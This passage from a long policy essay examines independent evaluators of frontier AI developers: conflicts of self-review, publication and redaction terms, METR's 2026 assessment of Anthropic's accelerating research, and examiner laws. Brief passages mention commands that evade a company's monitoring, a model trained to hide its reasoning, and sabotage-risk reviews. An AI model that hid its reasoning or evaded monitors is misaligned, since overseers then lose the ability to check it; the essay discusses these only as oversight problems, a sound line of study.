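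Having one team advise and another judge would only partly solve the problem. The judges would not be assessing repairs they had proposed themselves, but both teams would work for the same managers, and an unfavourable verdict would embarrass colleagues as well as the developer. IESBA counts work by anyone in the same firm as a source of self-review, and for listed companies it does not accept separate staff as a solution. Frontier developers affect at least as many people as most listed companies, so it is hard to see why a weaker rule should be enough for them.

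Separate teams would also strain an organisation as small as METR. The six METR employees at Anthropic already work apart from their colleagues, but that separation is meant to protect Anthropic's secrets. It would prevent self-review only if none of the six had advised Anthropic on the safeguards they now judge.

It would be better if separate organisations advised a developer and judged it. For example, if Redwood Research helped a developer repair its monitoring, METR could test the result. This would not be perfect, because the two organisations work closely together, and the developer would have to give both of them access. That may be too much to ask for most models, but the developer could do it for the few safeguards on which its safety case mainly depends.

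For everything else, the exception in the accounting code is a sensible model. An examiner could report any fault it finds and explain why it matters, while the developer designs the repair and decides whether to use it. An examiner that helps design a safeguard should say so in its report and let someone else judge the safeguard.

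## Who decides what the public may read

Agreements between developers and examiners determine who makes the final decision on what a report says. An examiner that helped design a safeguard, for example, can disclose this in its report only if the developer allows it. Readers need to know these terms to judge how far to trust a favourable report and what it means when no report appears.

### From approval to free publication

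Under the weakest terms, the examiner can publish only what the developer has approved. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under these terms, and SecureBio works under them at Anthropic. If no report appears, a reader cannot tell whether the developer blocked it, the examiner is still working or no review took place. A favourable report is weak evidence, because the developer can withhold approval until the examiner softens a passage. An unfavourable report is more convincing, since the developer could have blocked it.

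Unlimited redaction is slightly better for the examiner, because the developer can remove whatever it likes but cannot stop the report. Some existing contracts come close to this. According to Reuters, which saw one of them, they can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a contract treats everything the examiner learns inside the company as confidential, the examiner can publish little except its verdict and the results of testing public products. A favourable verdict may then be honest, but the published evidence may be one-sided, since the developer can keep the reassuring tests and remove the worrying ones. If the examiner publishes nothing, that suggests it had too little left to publish or did not want to publish a report full of gaps.

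METR's embedded team at Anthropic has better terms. Anthropic cannot veto its publications but can require redactions that fall into narrow categories defined in advance, Infobae reported. If METR found that staff had ignored an alarm, Anthropic could not remove the finding merely because it was embarrassing. A favourable report is therefore better evidence, and the lack of any report is harder to blame on the developer. But how much the public can learn depends heavily on how wide the categories are. If an examiner discovered that a particular training method had taught a model to hide its reasoning, a category as wide as "training information" would let the developer redact the method. Readers would then learn that the danger existed but not whether other companies' models might share it.

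An examiner may also have the right to say that the developer removed something and whether it mattered. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hid. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to it essential to the pilot.

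This right is most useful if the examiner comments on redactions every time. If every METR report stated that Anthropic had removed nothing important, readers could treat the absence of that sentence as a warning. The agreement would have to stop the developer from removing the sentence. An examiner also cannot comment on the removal of something it never saw. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo can list the questions this prevented it from answering, but it might not know about every record it missed.

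With free publication, the examiner can publish anything the law allows. METR has this freedom when it tests models that anyone can download, because it needs nothing from their developers. If an examiner with this freedom publishes nothing, that is its own choice. It may have found nothing, it may not have finished, or it may not want to upset a company it hopes to work with again. No one else has to approve a favourable report, so the reader only has to consider the examiner's own competence and motives.

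Under any of these terms, a report can also come too late. OpenAI says its protocols for embedded assessors provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means giving a company time to repair a flaw before telling the public. This is sensible if the examiner has found a gap in the company's monitoring, but if the examiner has found that a model is too dangerous to launch, a three-month delay could make the warning useless.

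### Ten companies, seven reports

Suppose an examiner reviews ten companies and lets any of them withdraw without telling the public. Seven get good results, and the three that get bad results withdraw. The examiner then publishes seven reports, all favourable and all accurate. A reader who judges the industry by these reports will think that every company is doing well, even though three of the ten did badly.

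Other terms would give the reader a different picture of the same ten companies:

| Terms | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Free publication | Seven good reports and three bad ones |
| Silent withdrawal | Seven good reports |
| Withdrawal, but with a public list of everyone who started | Seven good reports and three named companies without one |
| Approval before publication, if the three companies get their reports rewritten | Ten good reports, three of them misleading |

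For a reader who wants to know about one company, the right to approve is worse than the right to withdraw, because it can make the individual reports misleading. The right to withdraw distorts the collection of reports but leaves each published report accurate.

A public list of participants would solve much of the problem, although companies also withdraw for innocent reasons. Suppose one of the seven good companies had left because its staff were too busy. The reader would see six good reports and four companies without one, three of which had bad results. A reader who knew this pattern would put the chance of a bad result at 75 per cent for each missing company, compared with 30 per cent for a company picked at random from the ten. Staying silent would then look almost as bad as publishing a bad result. But a company that expects a bad result may refuse to take part at all.

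A right to withdraw can also affect reports on companies that stay, because an examiner who knows that a company may leave has a reason to criticize it gently.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR let companies withdraw without public notice from the pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report about all four.

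Until a company had approved some of its information for the public report, it could leave at any time and for any reason, and METR would not announce its departure. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed but might not know if a fifth had left.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR notified them by sending a draft a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

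However, each company could redact non-public information about itself or have METR present it anonymously. When a problem is presented anonymously, readers can't tell which company is responsible, so that company faces less pressure to fix it. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it stated that the companies had removed nothing else important to those conclusions. But it disclosed that the public version lacks a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. Losing them made the report less persuasive but did not change its conclusions.

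METR also held back in ways that no company could have required. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said that its work depends on strong working relationships with developers, and that this had influenced the offer of a silent exit and many smaller decisions.

METR says the claims it omitted were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and a careful author would leave out such claims about anyone. But METR's disclosure doesn't show whether it was equally strict with praise. A report that drops weak criticisms and keeps weak compliments will be too favorable, even if every sentence in it is true. Avoiding comparisons between the four companies is harder to defend as ordinary care, because it mostly helps the least safe of them.

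METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this, but it also wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments, by itself or others, to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Readers can take the report's criticisms seriously, because METR kept them despite its reasons for caution, but a lack of criticism does not show that a company did well.

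### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic's embedded evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in mid-October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies were worried about trade secrets. One added that the two sides had discussed letting a developer's employees observe embedded evaluators while they worked.

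Both sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Reuters published its story the following week, so the publicity cannot have caused that first change. All the sources were anonymous, and anyone who wanted better terms for evaluators had a reason to make the companies' demands sound severe.

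The companies' replies contradicted little of the account. Anthropic said that the description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, so it may have been accurate about some. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

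Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is partly justified, since a newcomer is more likely to misread a test result or reveal a secret by mistake. But it means that an evaluator must earn the company's trust before it may publish freely. An evaluator that is harsh from the start could find that trust harder to earn, and if its first report never appears, the public will not know why.

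On 14 October, METR published principles for outside assessments. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and that assessors publish on time and be open about redactions and the limits of their access, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV. Private interviews matter here because an evaluator cannot publish what employees are afraid to tell it. The next day, Anthropic announced that METR's embedded team had the right to publish without a veto.

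If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic went in about ten days from seeking strict control to giving up its veto over one evaluator. METR had unusual bargaining power because Amodei had named it as a suitable evaluator in the same essay as his promise. An evaluator without such an endorsement could not expect the same result. The one-page White House accord, which both companies had signed in September, did not help because it did not specify how reviews should work.

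Reuters also described how OpenAI had influenced METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the two nonprofits changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. The nonprofits said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. Such changes can still matter, because many more people will read a finding at the start of a summary than the same finding on page 40.

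The nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted worrying that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and said this had affected how they wrote, edited and redacted it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside, whether or not anyone says so. The nonprofits' worry is reasonable, but it would have made them more cautious even if OpenAI had asked for nothing.

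### Publishing the evidence

Evaluators' freedom to publish a verdict does not help readers much if they cannot see the evidence behind it, so Cotra wants evaluators to publish that too. She thinks much of the talk about verifying developers' claims is premature, because the science of how humans could lose control of AI is young and the companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish what they find.

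Cotra expects three benefits, the first being that companies could learn from one another. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, and attempts to organise this have been very difficult. Researchers therefore read their rivals' public reports, but these seldom contain enough practical detail for them to copy a safety method and test whether it works.

Evidence would also let scientists outside the industry take part in debates about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain less from rapid progress than company employees do, so they might accept slower development in return for more safety.

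The third benefit is that outsiders could judge the evaluators. For example, METR at first repeated a miscount in Anthropic's staff survey, and no outsider could have corrected it sooner, because the answers were confidential.

Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack includes an appendix on its methods, but METR did not publish its code or its prompts (the written instructions it gave to AI models). Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. That may be too optimistic, because the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents whose output was often wrong. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot check whether a badly worded instruction made the agents miss something.

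Developers reply that publishing some evidence would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public, rather than publishing everything itself. Anthropic and Cotra therefore agree that evaluators should publish some evidence, and differ mainly over how much.

Publishing evidence can help attackers, but the danger is often temporary. If an examiner finds a kind of command that a company's monitoring never detects, publishing an example would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitoring. Once the company has fixed the gap, the same example mostly helps other companies check their own systems. Some evidence, such as a model's detailed answers about pathogens, remains dangerous for much longer. In such cases, an examiner can publish the scores and leave out the answers.

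Trade secrets are a harder case, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence and a developer may not want them to. A developer loses little by sharing a good way to monitor agents if its customers do not choose models for their monitoring. By sharing a training method, it could lose a lead worth billions of dollars. But the two kinds of information can be hard to separate. In 2025, Anthropic used estimates of computing power to argue that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have made a sudden jump in ability. To check that argument, a reader would need figures that competitors would also like to have. Such figures lose much of their commercial value as newer models appear, so a developer could agree to release them after a year or two. That would be too late to affect the launch, but the figures would still help readers judge whether the examiner had been right.

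Openness also creates a problem for examiners, because developers can train on any test scenarios that examiners publish. If an examiner publishes only a sample that it will not use again, readers can see what kind of test the model faced, but they have to trust that the sample is typical.

### Other readers for the full text

A developer that will not show its evidence to the public might show it to a government. The British and American institutes already test unreleased models, and governments have long experience of keeping dangerous information secret. An official who read an unredacted report could warn other parts of the government about a threat that the public version had to omit. Sharing evidence with governments in this way works best when the evidence would help attackers.

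A government reader works less well when the public wants to know whether a company has been careless. The government may want its country's companies to succeed, or may have praised the company's safety record and prefer not to revise its opinion. Keeping findings inside the government can also hide the government's own failures. The deference of American bank examiners, for example, became widely known only after the financial crisis. A government reader would be more useful to the public if it had to announce whether the redactions had hidden anything important. Developers may also hesitate to give trade secrets to officials who could later take jobs with competitors, or whose computers may be less secure than the developers' own.

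In March 2026, METR compared Anthropic's full report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 with the version Anthropic planned to publish. METR assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Readers could not see the removed text, but they could at least learn what an outsider thought of the decision to remove it. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on five redacted passages when it examined Anthropic's February 2026 claims about automated research.

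Both times METR was checking a developer's claims, but an examiner could use the same method to check another examiner's report. Redwood Research, for example, could read METR's unredacted report on Anthropic and state whether the public version gives a fair impression. This would be especially valuable when the developer has redacted a lot, as in METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026. It would also be much faster than a second review, because reading a finished report takes days, while repeating the tests might take weeks.

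The second examiner would need to read only some of the reports. In the earlier model of a selfish examiner, shading a report saved $1 million on average and exposure cost $10 million, so honesty was the less expensive choice once the chance of exposure rose above 10 per cent. If a second examiner read one report in four, chosen at random, and noticed half of all misleading redactions, the chance of exposure would be 12.5 per cent, slightly above that threshold. The check would be much less effective if the developer chose which reports the second examiner read, or could pick a lenient examiner.

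Developers would object to another organisation learning their secrets, though a few people reading on the developer's premises would add little to the risk. A more serious weakness is that the second examiner sees only what the first one wrote. It could notice that a developer had removed an alarming result, but not that the first examiner had left one out of its draft to avoid an argument. To catch such an omission, it would also need the first examiner's notes and a sample of the original records.

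## METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic in 2026

In its report of 5 November 2026, which Anthropic heavily redacted, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and by how much. If it is, each new model may help build the next one sooner, and dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can hardly measure this themselves, because most of the research happens inside the companies and some models never go on sale.

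METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. It also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might soon stop the acceleration.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

Anthropic took part voluntarily. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees how the company applies its safety policy, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens,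 which METR used mostly to analyse data.

thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it received. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in training, and estimates of how much more efficient that training had become. Anthropic also shared staff numbers, its spending on AI agents, counts of code written, and surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but leaving out particularly sensitive ones.

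METR wrote that Anthropic "shared more information than was initially scoped", according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

METR worked entirely from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could look at sample tasks and the answers used to grade them, but it could not rerun the tests and had to accept Anthropic's scores. It also relied on two Anthropic researchers who knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. They met with METR often, collected and analyzed data, and commented on the work. Without them, METR would probably have needed much longer than eleven weeks, but they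 were also well placed to influence how METR understood the data.

One member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, and received an offer but declined it. This conflict is less worrying than it would be if the offer were still open. METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague who didn't share it review that person's work.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so there was no METR finding to suppress. But Anthropic had access to the figures and may have known what METR would find. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that the question remains open.

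### Benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The method estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' ability together, so it can compare an old model that took easy tests with a new one that took hard tests.

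METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before it ≈ 1.9

The estimated rate of progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

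The unreleased models strongly affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that they included three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. METR placed unreleased models on the timeline by the day most employees could use them. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

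The extra models also helped METR distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. These unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible, whereas the public models alone could also fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. An outsider could not have obtained this evidence by testing products on sale.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty was distributed among the tasks, and most of the alternatives it tried fit the data about equally well but gave very different answers.

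| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure it got with models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise may not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Which explanation is right matters because progress at 1.4 times the old rate would be much less alarming than progress at twice the old rate.

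The result also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. If Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, the later acceleration would look larger than it should. For example, if a normal rate for that period would have been 20 per cent higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration would be 1.9 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.6.

The AECI also covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Solving more of them is useful in research, but a researcher also has to decide which problem is worth working on, and a benchmark is a poor measure of that. Many of Anthropic's tests are also becoming so easy that they can't distinguish between its best models.

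METR also had reasons to think its figure might be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening pages, lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR took these doubts into account in its overall judgment, along with evidence it could not publish. Most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

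### How much of the change was due to AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training compute faster than before, but there were other possible causes besides AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. To measure the share properly, METR would have needed a second Anthropic with the same people and computers but without AI tools. Instead, it had to ask staff what they would have done without AI and combine their answers with data that fitted several explanations.

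The highest productivity estimates came from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. In October they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, about double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because faster individual work does not speed up a company by the same amount.

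A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose AI makes half of the work of building a model 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54

The company finishes its work about 1.8 times as fast, even though its employees correctly report a twelvefold gain on half of it. The poll result is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but it would also be compatible with a much smaller or larger estimate if AI helped with a different share of the work.

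The interviews gave METR a better idea of how AI might help. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that colleagues had skipped some experiments when a single idea could take up to two days to set up. The researcher said that with AI they now tested many more. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they saw signs that this might change soon.

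### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

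The missing evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better methods improve training) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data it had shared, so readers got only a summary.

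The redactions make METR's conclusion about bottlenecks especially hard to check. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If this is right, progress could accelerate further. But METR's understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Readers cannot see what changed METR's mind, so an outside expert who knew of an important bottleneck could not tell whether METR had already considered it.

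METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" and that the report was not transparent about its evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Its complaint is more credible because it had this reason to keep quiet.

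McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic did so because the details were commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still assessing the arguments on both sides.

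The danger of helping others go faster is real, especially if METR is right about the acceleration. But Anthropic also gains commercially when its competitors lack this information, and readers cannot tell which reason led to any particular redaction. The danger is a stronger reason to redact methods than measurements. A description of a new training technique could let a competitor copy it, while a figure for an efficiency gain would mainly show the competitor that the gain was possible. That could still help the competitor decide what to look for, so there is some reason to redact measurements too.

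thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to see the whole report, if necessary by issuing a subpoena. Members of Congress could then ask METR and Anthropic about the missing evidence, although that would not let independent scientists check it.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, and describe new steps to strengthen safety and security. It could give readers a second interpretation of the data, but it could replace the evidence missing from METR's report only if Anthropic published figures it had just removed.

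### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its August risk report two days after METR began work. The report is 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best tests of the ability to automate research had become too easy.

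In the public version, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim on the day the report came out. METR also read the less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

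METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public report said "less than two", which was correct, but a reader could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

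METR's later finding that progress had doubled does not by itself prove Anthropic's August claim wrong. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the progress of Anthropic's models in October with their progress in earlier years. On a simple reading of METR's estimates, the pace had risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase. Without that contribution the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The true effect would be larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period, but nobody knows how much larger. The private version of the August report is therefore better evidence against Anthropic's public wording than METR's headline figure.

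On the same day as its own assessment, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A model may cross such a threshold while still being unable to cause a catastrophe, because companies set it early enough to prepare before a danger becomes serious.

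Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review. After reading her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Her conclusion may differ partly because the review covered models from July, while the assessment described October.

The review appeared nearly 12 weeks after the risk report. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, so METR's reassurance about the July models was already out of date in one important respect. If Anthropic now makes almost two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in a single year, then 12 weeks bring roughly as much change as 23 weeks did before, and a reviewer who takes as long as before will fall further behind.

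*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that helps choose the company's board, can also request an outside review but had not done so for the August report. If the trust had requested one, the decision to seek a second opinion would have come from a body meant to look beyond Anthropic's commercial interests, but METR would have been no more independent of the company.

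### How far METR went against its host

METR found that progress had doubled, but an examiner who wanted to please Anthropic could have reached the same figure. Dario Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Rapid progress might also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. NDTV reported that it could be the largest such sale ever.

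METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is better evidence of impartiality. METR said publicly that the report had understated the acceleration, which bears on whether Anthropic's own safety rules call for stronger precautions. It also used its opening paragraph to object to the redactions. To Anthropic's credit, it let METR publish at least some of the private figures that supported METR's criticism, though it could have removed them.

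METR also seems to have changed its mind because of the evidence. Its staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress had depended heavily on adding computing power. It would be easier to suspect METR of seeing what it expected if it had believed from the start that AI was rapidly accelerating research. But the evidence persuaded most of the team, not all of it, and readers cannot tell which members had the better argument.

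The six METR employees who joined Anthropic in October work under different terms, which limit redactions to narrow categories set in advance. If those categories include training efficiency and computing power, Anthropic could still remove much of the same evidence.

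## Standards and laws that govern examiners

Anthropic set the terms for METR's embedded team by contract, and Anthropic could offer the next examiner worse terms. Professional standards could discourage examiners from accepting poor terms, and laws could stop developers from imposing them. Both are at an early stage. Among the main American, British and European bodies concerned with AI safety, only the European Commission can make a developer accept an examiner that the developer did not choose.

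### Rules that examiners set themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group whose chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce. Its standard, AEF-1, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest.

Without SecureBio's answers about OpenAI's Astra model, readers would have known only that an outside group had tested the model's abilities in biology, not how little time the group had. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment but then received only four days. SecureBio also noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

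The standard did not get SecureBio any more time, however. An evaluator that refuses such conditions loses its access, and the developer can release the model anyway or find a less demanding one. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. AEF-1 would have more force if developers had to comply with it.

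Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for auditors. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. Cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors would weaken both loyalty to a former employer and the hope of a future job. Auditors would also have to disclose their financial relationships. Auditors' fees are harder to deal with, and the proposal only calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

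One such way is a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pool money for assessments and that the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, start the fund. The Forum would be a poor judge of which examiners to pay, since its members are the developers. Its own report on outside assessments says its members carry them out "where appropriate".

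Accountants have firmer rules about ownership, fees and other business. Under their international ethics code, an audit firm may not own shares in a company it audits. If one listed client supplies more than 15 per cent of the firm's fees for five years in a row, the firm must normally stop auditing it. The code also prohibits any significant joint business with the client, which would probably disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic. METR would meet all these rules. However, METR depends on Anthropic for access, which has no real equivalent in accounting because the law requires companies to give auditors access to their records.

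Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to enforce the rules, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and can fine firms or bar them from the work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Until such a body exists, readers of an AEF-1 disclosure mostly have to trust that what the evaluator discloses is true.

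### What the laws provide

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third American state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audits from 2028. On 9 September, California's governor signed a law on designating examiners (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license examiners nationally. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

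| Rule | Who selects the examiner | Who pays | Access | What is published | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | State can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | None required | No audit report required | No penalty; an audit can count as evidence in court |
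| EU code of practice | Developer | Not fixed, but access is free for some evaluators | As the developer promised by signing | Summaries where needed | Developer must take the finding into account |
| European Commission's powers | Commission | Commission | Documents and the model, including source code | No general duty | Commission can demand repairs or a recall, backed by large fines |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers (bill) | Developer, from a licensed list | Not stated, presumably the developer | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Recommended repairs; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
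| White House accord | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Nothing enforceable |

In the accord of 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, according to NPR. A company could arguably keep its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator by paying a consultant of its choice and forbidding it to publish. If the company broke the promise, nobody could take it to court. The accord may still help a little, since a signatory with no outside examiner would now have to explain why.

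### Auditing a company's own promises

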